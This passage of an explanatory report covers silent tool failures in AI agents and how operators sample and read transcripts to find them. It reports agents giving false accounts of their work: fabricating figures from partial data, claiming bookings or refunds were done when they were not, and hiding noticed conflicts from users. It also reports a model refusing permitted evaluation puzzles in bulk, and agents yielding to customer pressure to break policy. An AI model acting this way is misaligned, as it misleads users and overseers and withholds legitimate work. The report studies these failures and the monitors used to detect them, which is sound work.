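In *SilentProbe*, the form of each failure depended on the service. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) instead inserted faults deliberately, to compare how agents handle explicit errors and wrong values in the same tasks. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for travel booking, share trading, messaging and similar work. There were 1,920 trials, each with one fault or none.

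Three faults were loud, meaning the agent received an error message. The tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a parameter as unknown. In the quiet fault, the call succeeded but returned a wrong result, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list missing an item. An LLM judge read the call, the result and the agent's next words, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge did not know which trials had a fault.

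| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes object to sound results. Suppose that an agent that misses a wrong value still objects to something 26.8% of the time. If d is the share of wrong values that agents really notice, then

d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588

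which gives d ≈ 44%. The same correction puts explicit errors at about 88%. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

Agents detected the three loud faults at rates within half a point of each other, although the faults call for different responses. Agents seem to react to the error message itself. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare the result with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list.

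Kraishan also checked whether each trial left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, which is too close to call a difference. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. However, comparing database states would miss errors that occur when an agent only reads a wrong value, because those errors go into its reply to the user and leave the database unchanged.

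### Why partial data is worse than a refusal

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compares nine kinds of fault in tasks with real files and databases. Four models completed 2,100 runs with a fault. The paper counts an answer as fabricated if it presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

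| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returned only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool denied access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. The agent added the rows correctly and received no error message about the missing ones.

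These faults differ in more than one way, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a controlled version that changed only the content of the tool's result. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with a valid but empty result, and 16% with a message that the data was unavailable. They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. When the tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

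Silent ingestion also weakens a common safeguard. The researchers added a monitor that checked the figures in each answer against the tool results and asked the agent to correct any mismatch. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. The monitor can miss these errors because a sum of half the rows matches the rows the agent received, just as the airline's old refund window matched the old policy.

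An agent that notices a wrong value still has to fetch the right one and use it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated these steps in tests based on real e-commerce workflows. Ten recent models took over each task from the same point, where the latest tool result was correct, plausibly wrong, or an explicit failure. The wrong value roughly halved the success rate and did more damage than the explicit failure. Agents often failed to notice it. Those that noticed didn't always repeat the call, and those that repeated it didn't always use the corrected value in the answer. Adding a small checker made agents notice wrong values and repeat calls more often, but improved their final answers only a little.

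Zhang and colleagues excluded out-of-date values from the test, on the grounds that an agent can't recognise one without evidence of when it was true. Their results therefore cover only errors an agent had some chance of catching.

### Noticing a problem and not mentioning it

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that agents rarely warn the user when they spot a bad tool result. The researchers gave 14 models altered results from three tools, such as a search result that named a former German chancellor instead of the current one.

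| Tool | Wrong content reached the final answer | Same, for items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries written by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code that does a calculation | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, also passed on the wrong content about half the time.

In the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained the wrong content included a warning to the user. When two Qwen models passed on a wrong calculation, their reasoning included a note about a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs, and in most of those runs it also contained the right value. A transcript that includes the reasoning would therefore expose many of these failures, but some providers give developers only a summary of it. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries included a conflict in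 only 4% of the runs in which it passed on a wrong calculation.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing faults was clearest for Qwen, but three pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In the file and database tests, however, agents fabricated answers less often with written reasoning (17.3% of runs) than without it (25.6%).

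Both results could be right. Kaynar and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same models, whereas Kraishan compared models that had been trained differently. Kraishan's judge also relied on what the agent wrote, so a model that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

General instructions to be careful did little about silent faults. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They flagged 59.6% of wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate, which cut the fabrication rate from 15% to 6% when the tool denied access. When the tool returned only partial data, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it, since the agents didn't know that anything was missing.

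A more specific instruction worked somewhat better. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The share of wrong calculations that reached the answer fell from 40% to 30%, and the share of wrong search results that did so fell from 75% to 70%.

### From a malformed character to a platform crisis

These were all experiments, but Wu studied a real system, a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, summarise them and send digests to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu wrote full analyses of 22 incidents in which the system was failing while all its automatic indicators showed success, and sorted them into five classes.

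| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | Correct code behaves differently on the machine where it runs | 1 |
| Wrong design assumption | The code relies on a file location or format that doesn't match reality | 4 |
| Swallowed or diluted error | One layer discards an error, or passes it on without its cause | 5 |
| Chained fabrication | A model turns polluted input into confident, false text | 4 |
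| Operational omission or forensic blind spot | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty output looks normal | 8 |

The clearest case of chained fabrication began with a single character:

1. A nightly job was collecting material from about 290 notes, and some text copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the program while it was writing a request to a model. The request arrived incomplete, and the reply was an error 400.
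3. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the same output channel that the job used for its findings.
4. The job stored the error messages in its cache as if they were findings from the notes.
5. A second model received the cache with instructions to look for themes. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

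The model followed its instructions, and error messages about a platform look a little like news of a platform in trouble. Wu made several repairs, the most important of which was a one-line change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

The owner received only the digest, so they could have caught the error only by finding the crisis implausible. A reviewer with a transcript of step 5 would see a list of error messages where the notes should be. The system has to store the model's input for this to work, because a reviewer who sees only the finished digest has no more information than the owner had.

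An error can be just as hard to trace when its message loses detail along the way. For two days, the evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply gave this reason, but three layers of software each shortened the message, and the version that reached the owner left the reason out.

### Thirteen hours to sixty days

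The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved notes in a file whose name had a special meaning for the surrounding software. The file's contents triggered an instruction to answer every message with a standard acknowledgement. Another component removed these acknowledgements before delivery, so the owner received no replies for 13 hours, even though a transcript of the model's output would show an answer to every message.

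The longest incident was a failing backup to an external drive. The operating system was denying access to the drive, and it silently blocked the diagnostic tools as well. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. As in the seat search, finding nothing and being unable to look produced the same result.

According to Wu, a person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks showed no problem during most of the incidents. The tests found almost none of the silent failures, partly because a problem that a test caught at once never became a silent failure.

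Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's regular audits could have caught them. The audits would have fully caught none in advance and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. Such audits are therefore good at stopping known problems from recurring, but operators need another way to find new ones.

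The 70% comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with an AI assistant that had helped build the system, and no independent reviewer checked the classifications. Undiscovered failures are missing, so the true range may extend well beyond 60 days. The person who found most of the failures was reading finished output, not full transcripts. The figure supports checking what users receive, but it doesn't measure how many failures a transcript reviewer would find.

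*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar failures at IBM. A test program sent a model an unsupported setting and discarded the error 400 that the model's service returned. Every task then failed after a single model call, but the log looked plausible. Separately, one part of IBM's CUGA assistant never saved any memories. An evaluation found that memory made no significant difference, and the team later discovered that the memory store had never grown. The paper recommends checking that each task makes a minimum number of model calls and that the memory store grows. Both checks take little effort and don't require anyone to read a transcript.

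### False success

If the user asked for an action instead of information, the chain can end in false success, where the model claims to have completed the action but the outcome shows otherwise. A customer who is wrongly told that their flight has been moved to Saturday has no reason to check until they get to the airport.

An agent can look things up, never make the requested change, and still report that it finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. Long runs of read requests followed by a claim to have finished were the strongest sign that an agent had falsely reported success. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried repeatedly to make the change. Even with written reasoning, agents didn't always check their work. In customer-service tests, one Qwen model tended to explain why its action should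 have worked without looking at the database.

False success can also begin outside the model. In Wu's study, when the model call in a weekly review job failed, a backup program filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file recorded that a model had written it.

A transcript can make a false report of success seem more or less likely, but it can't prove whether the task was done. For example, if the assistant says in four conversations that it has moved the flight to Saturday, the transcripts alone can't confirm that it did.

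| What happened | What the transcript contains | Flight in the database | False success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never called the booking function | No call | Friday | Yes |
| The call failed and the reply ignored the error | An error | Friday | Yes |
| The system accepted the call, but a later step failed | A success message | Friday | Yes |
| The call timed out, but the change went through | An error | Saturday | No |

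The third transcript looks the same as one from a conversation in which everything worked. The fourth looks like the second, though in the fourth the assistant's claim happens to be true. A missing call does not prove that the booking was never changed, because the log may be incomplete or a staff member may have changed the booking by hand.

*MCAIR* (2026) uses a different definition, which compares the agent's final report with the recorded steps of the run. The third conversation is faithful by that test, and the fourth is not. The test is a reasonable way to judge whether the agent had grounds for its claim. But the customer needs to know which day the flight is, and the operator has to check the database to find that out.

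An agent can change the database and still fail at its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined simulated airline tasks in which the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had returned an error. If an agent cancels a ticket against the rules and then reports the cancellation, the report is true, so this is not false success. A reviewer has to compare the outcome with the policy to find the failure.

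For its own bookings, the airline can run a program that looks up the booking whenever the assistant says it changed a flight, and compares the dates. The program should check soon afterwards or use the booking's change history, because the customer may phone the next day and change the flight again.

The assistant changed nothing when it answered the Lisbon question, so there is no such outcome to check. The airline can instead borrow from the three-call test and repeat the search without the cabin filter. If that search returns 14 seats in a cabin called "premium", the empty list came from a faulty query.

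## Sampling transcripts and reading them

The airline can check a changed booking against its database, but many answers leave no record to check outside the conversation, so somebody has to read the transcript. The airline's staff can't read every transcript from an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a week, so they have to pick a sample. The sample's size and design determine which failures they can find.

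### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of conversations. One randomly chosen transcript misses it with probability 1 − p, and n transcripts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them contains the failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure occurs in | Chance that 100 transcripts include one | Chance that 600 transcripts include one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
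|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 conversations | 99% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 95% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 45% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | About 300,000 |

Reading randomly chosen transcripts works well for finding common failures but is impractical for very rare ones. To find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the airline's staff would have to read every conversation for 30 weeks.

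The same formula gives an upper limit when readers find nothing. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of an empty sample solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if staff read 600 random transcripts and find no invented policies, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.5%. At 10,000 conversations a week, that could still mean up to 50 with invented policies. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, staff would need to read about 3,000 transcripts and find none, and to lower it to 1 in 100,000, they would need to read about 300,000.

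Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the airline's 600 transcripts are in Spanish and none of those 30 contains a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate for Spanish speakers is 3/30, or 10%.

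The rule holds only if readers recognise every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the airline's readers catch only 60% of invented policies, the limit rises from 0.5% to 3 / (0.6 × 600), or about 0.8%. If a failure leaves no trace in the transcript, readers cannot detect it, and reading more transcripts will not give a limit on its rate.

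When readers find failures, the sample size determines how precisely they can estimate the failure rate. Twelve failures in 600 random transcripts give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. Halving the width of that interval requires reading about four times as many transcripts.

### Reading more of what matters

In a *stratified sample*, staff divide the conversations into groups and draw at random from each. This lets them read more from a small but important group. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations but deserve far more than 5% of the reading.

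Suppose an airline's assistant changes a booking in 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly conversations and only answers questions in the rest. A random sample of 400 conversations would include about 40 with booking changes. Staff instead read 200 transcripts with booking changes and 200 without.

| Group | Conversations | Transcripts read | Failures found | Conversations each transcript represents | Estimated failures |
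|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| Booking changes | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 34 | | 330 |

Dividing 34 by 400 gives a failure rate of 8.5%, which is far too high because booking changes make up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each transcript by the number of conversations it represents gives an estimated 330 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 3.3%. Each transcript's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, and the same rule works for any number of groups.

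*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used weights to correct for oversampling. Add-ons with bundled scripts made up 11.5% of the population, but the researchers made them 40% of the sample to get enough cases. To restore the population's proportions, each of these add-ons should count as 0.115 / 0.40, or about 0.29 of an add-on.

Selection chances can also vary from item to item. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A model gives each post a risk score, and posts with more views and higher scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. Weighting each sampled post by one over its selection chance then corrects the estimated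 rate for this uneven sampling. The sampling formula also adds a small constant to every score so that posts scored as harmless can still be selected, because weighting can't correct for posts that have no chance of selection.

Heavy weights make an estimate unstable. If the airline had read only 20 of the question-only transcripts, each would represent 450 conversations, and a single failure would raise the estimated overall rate by 4.5 percentage points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in a method that makes a model fail more often and then reweights the failures. The method's estimates are correct on average, but a batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

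### Why a targeted sample gives no rate

In a *targeted sample*, staff pick transcripts that look suspicious. In their hamel.dev guide *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar suggest looking at transcripts with negative feedback, repeated attempts, unusually long conversations or extreme numbers of tool calls. For agents, Dubois and colleagues add runs that nearly reached their step limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

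Such samples turn up examples quickly but are little help in estimating how common a failure is. Suppose 200 of the airline's 10,000 conversations contain the words "that's wrong", and staff find that 120 of them are real failures. The search phrase then has a precision of 60%. The overall failure rate is 1.2% if the other 9,800 conversations contain no failures and 21.2% if they contain 2,000, but the targeted sample would look the same in both cases.

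The solution is to read a random sample of the other 9,800 as well, so that the two samples together form a stratified sample. Searches based on known signals also tend to find known problems, so Husain and Shankar recommend including some random transcripts in every batch.

A review doesn't always need to estimate a rate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the purpose of an analysis determines how much proof it needs. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough, and the main risk is missing one. A targeted search makes more sense for that question than reading 600 random transcripts.

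### From free notes to failure types

Husain and Shankar call their reading method *error analysis*. It borrows from grounded theory, a social-science method from the 1960s in which researchers build categories from their data instead of starting with a hypothesis.

The reader should be someone who knows the business, such as an experienced customer-service agent at the airline. They read each transcript and write down in their own words whatever went wrong, without a checklist, which researchers call *open coding*. The reader should describe each problem and leave the diagnosis for later. They should include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as the assistant having no way to send a boarding pass. Beginners should note the first failure in each transcript, since it often causes the later ones.

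Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 transcripts this way before asking an AI model for suggestions, because its guesses can bias the reader. Thirty random transcripts have a 96% chance of including a failure that affects one conversation in ten.

Next, the reader groups similar notes into failure types, a step called *axial coding*, and counts the notes in each. At the airline, the result might look like this:

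| Note on the transcript | Failure type |
|---|---|
| "Says the refund is on its way. The refund tool returned an error." | False success |
| "Promises that a confirmation email has gone out. It never called the email tool." | False success |
| "Two Friday flights. Moved the earlier one without asking." | Acted on an unclear request |
| "Customer asked about a wheelchair at the gate. Got the rules for checking one in." | Answered a different question |

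A language model can propose groupings, but someone has to check them. Husain and Shankar warn that a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different fixes. Husain and Shankar start from about 100 transcripts chosen for variety, so their failure counts help to set priorities but don't estimate how often each failure occurs.

Each type then needs a written definition that another person can apply. For false success, the definition might be: "Fail if the reply describes an action as complete but the transcript contains no successful tool call for it. An offer to do something passes." Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail judgments to a 1-to-5 scale because readers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure.

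### A second reader

To test the definition, a second person labels some of the same transcripts without seeing the first reader's labels. Dubois and colleagues also recommend randomising the order of the transcripts and not telling readers what result the researchers expect. The two readers then calculate kappa and discuss the transcripts they labelled differently.

Suppose the assistant wrote "Your refund is being processed" after the tool returned "pending". The first reader passed it because the tool call succeeded. The second failed it because the customer would think the airline had approved the refund. They disagreed because the definition didn't cover pending requests, so they added a rule and relabeled the transcripts it affected.

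Low agreement is common even among specialists. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents work together, four experts labelled transcripts on several dimensions. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.398 on the grounding dimension.

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give the final say to one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". This avoids long arguments and keeps labels fairly consistent. But if nobody else reads the same transcripts, the company can't tell whether the expert's labels depend on unwritten assumptions. Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers for subjective qualities such as tone, but say one careful reader may be enough for objective ones. A reasonable compromise for the airline is one main reader, plus a second who labels perhaps 50 of the transcripts whenever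 a definition changes.

### When to stop

Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 100 transcripts and continuing until new ones stop revealing new failure types or changing the existing types. Qualitative researchers call this point *saturation*.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an explicit rule for when to stop reading transcripts. Language models read agent transcripts in batches and maintain a list of behaviour types. The system stops when two batches in a row each add fewer than a set number of new types.

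Lu and colleagues also compared the system's lists with failure types that experts had found in the same transcripts. On three sets of tasks, the lists covered 74%, 75% and 91% of the experts' types, so a list can reach saturation and still be incomplete. The lists also included some types that the experts had not found, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. The system used language models to read the transcripts, so human readers might miss more or less.

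Alan Turing's method gives a rough estimate of what a sample has missed. If three failure types have each appeared exactly once in 100 random transcripts, about 3 in 100 of the remaining conversations probably contain a type that isn't on the list yet. At the airline, that would be about 300 conversations a week.

Saturation is also temporary, because a new model, prompt or product feature can introduce new failures. Husain and Shankar recommend repeating the analysis after any significant change.

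### Readers change their criteria as they read

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found a reason to doubt that definitions should be written before anyone reads a transcript. They asked nine people with experience building language-model products to grade a model's outputs and create automatic checks that matched their grades. The model's task was to identify and describe up to three well-known people, companies or other entities in each of 100 tweets.

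The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

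People therefore need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because the developers in the study adapted their criteria to what the model produced, and a new model would produce something else. The evidence is limited, because the nine developers used the tool for at most 40 minutes and didn't deploy the checks they made. Still, Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they discover common mistakes.

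Only one of the two kinds of drift improves the review. The airline's reader may realise after 80 transcripts that the assistant should always mention the change fee, and adding that criterion is an improvement. But if the reader stops counting a missing fee as a failure because they have seen so many replies without it, they have lowered the standard to match what the model does.

A change in the definitions, or in how readers apply them, can distort a trend. If readers find 12 failures in 100 transcripts in June and 8 in 100 in July, the assistant may have improved, or the grading may have become more lenient. To find out, readers can date each version of the definitions and regrade the June transcripts under July's version. Mixing a few old transcripts into each new batch, with the old labels hidden, would also show whether a reader still grades them the same way.

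Trying to grade consistently can also cause problems. One participant twice failed an output they thought was acceptable, just to match their earlier grades. If they had changed the earlier grades instead, the labels would have been consistent and reflected what they believed.

### Refusals hidden in 6,390 test runs

The best-documented findings from reading transcripts come from tests of AI agents, where each run normally ends in a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why.

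The UK AI Security Institute gave each of nine models 71 cybersecurity puzzles and ten attempts at each puzzle, which produced 6,390 transcripts. To solve a puzzle, a model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system or analysing a program. Many transcripts were more than 10,000 words long.

Researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten puzzles and noted anything odd. One model, which the institute calls B4, often refused to take part. They then checked how common these refusals were across all the runs. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

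All these runs had been scored as failures to solve the puzzle. After reading the transcripts, the institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the puzzles it had refused to attempt.

Other models gave up less openly. They stopped using their tools and wrote summaries, asked for help or declared the puzzle impossible. One model's resignation message began "My dearest friend". The researchers did not know to look for such messages until they had read some, but could then search for them automatically.

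The institute acknowledges that the researchers had no fixed procedure for recording what they noticed during the manual reading, and that they didn't draw the sample in a way that would put statistical limits on how common each problem was. The figures for B4 came from the later counts.

### Faulty tests and persuadable agents

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has a policy document and a booking database, and the test compares the agent's actions with an answer key. The researchers used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

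They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the others. Two LLM judges then read the failed runs and assessed whether the agent or the test was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50:

| Problem with the task | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
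| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database or the grading is faulty | 8 | The flight date differs between the reservation and the database |

The main score was the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Low scores had helped to identify those tasks, so removing them was bound to raise the average. The evidence that they were flawed comes from the manual check, not from the higher average.

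A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks. Although both teams could consult an answer key and a written policy, they agreed on only 41 tasks, for a kappa of about 0.64. The LLM judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including most of the 25 but also many that the researchers considered sound.

Reading the transcripts also revealed a weakness that didn't show up in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, granting credits, refunds or upgrades that the customer wasn't entitled to. Thirteen tasks are too few for precise rates, but a difference that large is worth investigating before launch.

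### What carries over to real conversations

The rates in both studies come from test runs and don't apply to deployed assistants. Real customers don't follow a script, few ask for help with hacking puzzles, and the models have since changed.

The researchers' method of choosing transcripts is also hard to copy. Each run had a score, so they could start with the failed ones, and they could compare many attempts at the same task. The real airline has no such score, so its silent failures are mixed in with the successes, and most conversations happen only once. Random samples therefore matter more in deployment than they did in these studies.

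These problems could easily occur in deployment. An operator that counts unfinished tasks can mistake refusals for inability, as the institute nearly did with B4. An airline's policy can contradict its database, and if the airline blames the assistant, it may replace the model and leave the contradiction in place. Customers also ask for exceptions, and a customer who gets an improper refund has no reason to complain, but a reader who knows the policy can recognise that failure from the transcript alone.

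### What readers miss

A reader who doesn't know the airline's rules can still catch many problems. Husain says that even in specialised fields where he is an outsider, he often finds obvious faults, such as chatbots that get confused when people send several short messages in a row. But only someone who knows the current refund window will notice that an answer is out of date. The owner who caught most of the incidents in Wu's study knew what the system was supposed to produce. For transcripts in another language, Husain and Shankar advise against relying on machine translation, since it can lose the tone and cultural meaning that a reader needs to judge a reply.

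Long agent runs are difficult to read, even for experts. Most of the institute's transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and few people can read that much tool output without skimming. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, or reading about five turns on either side of an important moment. Husain and Shankar suggest hiding tool results until the reader asks for them. These shortcuts save effort, but readers who use them can miss failures. If a customer writes "don't book anything until I confirm" in message 12 of 200 and the agent books anyway, someone who reads only the beginning and end may see a completed booking and mark the run as a success.

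Fluent writing can persuade a reviewer as easily as it persuades a customer, which may be one reason people missed errors that OpenAI's grading model caught. Reviewers may catch more errors if they read the request and the tool results first, and decide what a good answer would contain before looking at the reply.

The airline can also plant failures to measure how many its readers miss. Staff might take 20 sound transcripts, change a fee or delete a successful tool call in each, and mix them into the normal batch. If a reader catches 14 of the 20, that reader's sensitivity to the planted failures is about 70%, and staff can use this figure to calculate the upper limit. Planted failures may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so the figure is only an estimate of sensitivity to real failures.

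A reader can't see an outcome that the transcript doesn't record. Husain and Shankar recommend displaying the outcome next to the conversation, so that the reader can answer "Has an appointment been made?" instead of "Did the tool call succeed?" For a flight change, the review screen could show the current reservation and its change history.

Where no such record exists, readers who can only choose pass or fail have to guess. A third label, "can't tell", records the uncertainty. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 26.1% of the add-ons counted as vulnerable when the researchers left out uncertain cases, and 29.9% when they included them. If the airline's readers fail 10 of 200 random transcripts, pass 170 and can't judge 20, the failure rate in the sample is between 5% and 15%. Reading more transcripts of the same kind won't narrow that range, but looking up the outcomes of those 20 conversations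 might.

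## Automated classifiers of logs

An airline's staff might read 400 of the 10,000 conversations their assistant handles in a week. A log classifier can label all 10,000, so it can catch rare failures that a sample of 400 would probably miss. But it can only catch failures that are detectable from its input, and even a small false positive rate can produce hundreds of false alarms over 10,000 conversations.

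| Kind of classifier | What goes in | What comes out | Failures it can find | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or structural rule | Text, tool calls, error codes, run length | Match or no match | An ignored tool error, a missing tool call | Unexpected wording, wrong content |
| Small trained model | Counts of words or tool calls, after training on labelled examples | A score | Failures with typical wording or sequences of actions | Types absent from the examples |
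| LLM judge | A transcript and definitions, ideally with the relevant policy or records | A label and an explanation | Contradictions between the reply and the supplied evidence | Stale retrieval, if the judge gets the same old document |
| Clustering | Vectors that represent messages or steps | Groups of similar items | Recurring behaviour nobody thought to look for | One-off failures, wrong answers that resemble right ones |

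### Keyword and structural rules

When AI agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles, Dubois and colleagues found transcripts in which agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous". They then searched the agents' messages for the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but a manual review showed that the wording of refusals varied, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A longer word list would find more refusals, but it would also flag more harmless messages, such as "Sorry for the wait, here is your booking."

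Structural rules check the form of a run instead of its wording. The airline could flag every reply that confirms a flight change when the transcript has no successful booking call. Such rules reliably catch the faults they describe but no others. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted six types of fault in runs from a simulated support desk. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, such as a refund without an eligibility check, and none of the other two.

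In one type of fault that the original eight rules missed, the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy. A new rule requiring the full sequence of steps caught all 50 of these faults, with no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. But when a real model ran the desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight had passed. Real agents probably vary their steps more than the script did.

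The length of a run can help indicate whether it failed. In Naagarajan and Streif (2026), *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, failing agents in simulated airline tasks worked longer before giving up, but failing retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so a length threshold that works for one assistant may be useless for another.

### Small trained models

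A small model learns from labelled transcripts. One common design counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each transcript, gives more weight to those that few other transcripts contain, and learns which ones tend to accompany a failure. The model gives each transcript a score, and the operator sets the score at which a transcript is flagged.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank transcripts, regardless of the threshold the operator picks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

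Advani compared small trained models with LLM judges at detecting false success. The main data were 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The runs covered eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A program compared the final state of each run with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. Advani then used text patterns to sort these failures by the agent's last message.

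| Last message | Label | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion ("successfully", "all set") and admits no failure | False success | 616 |
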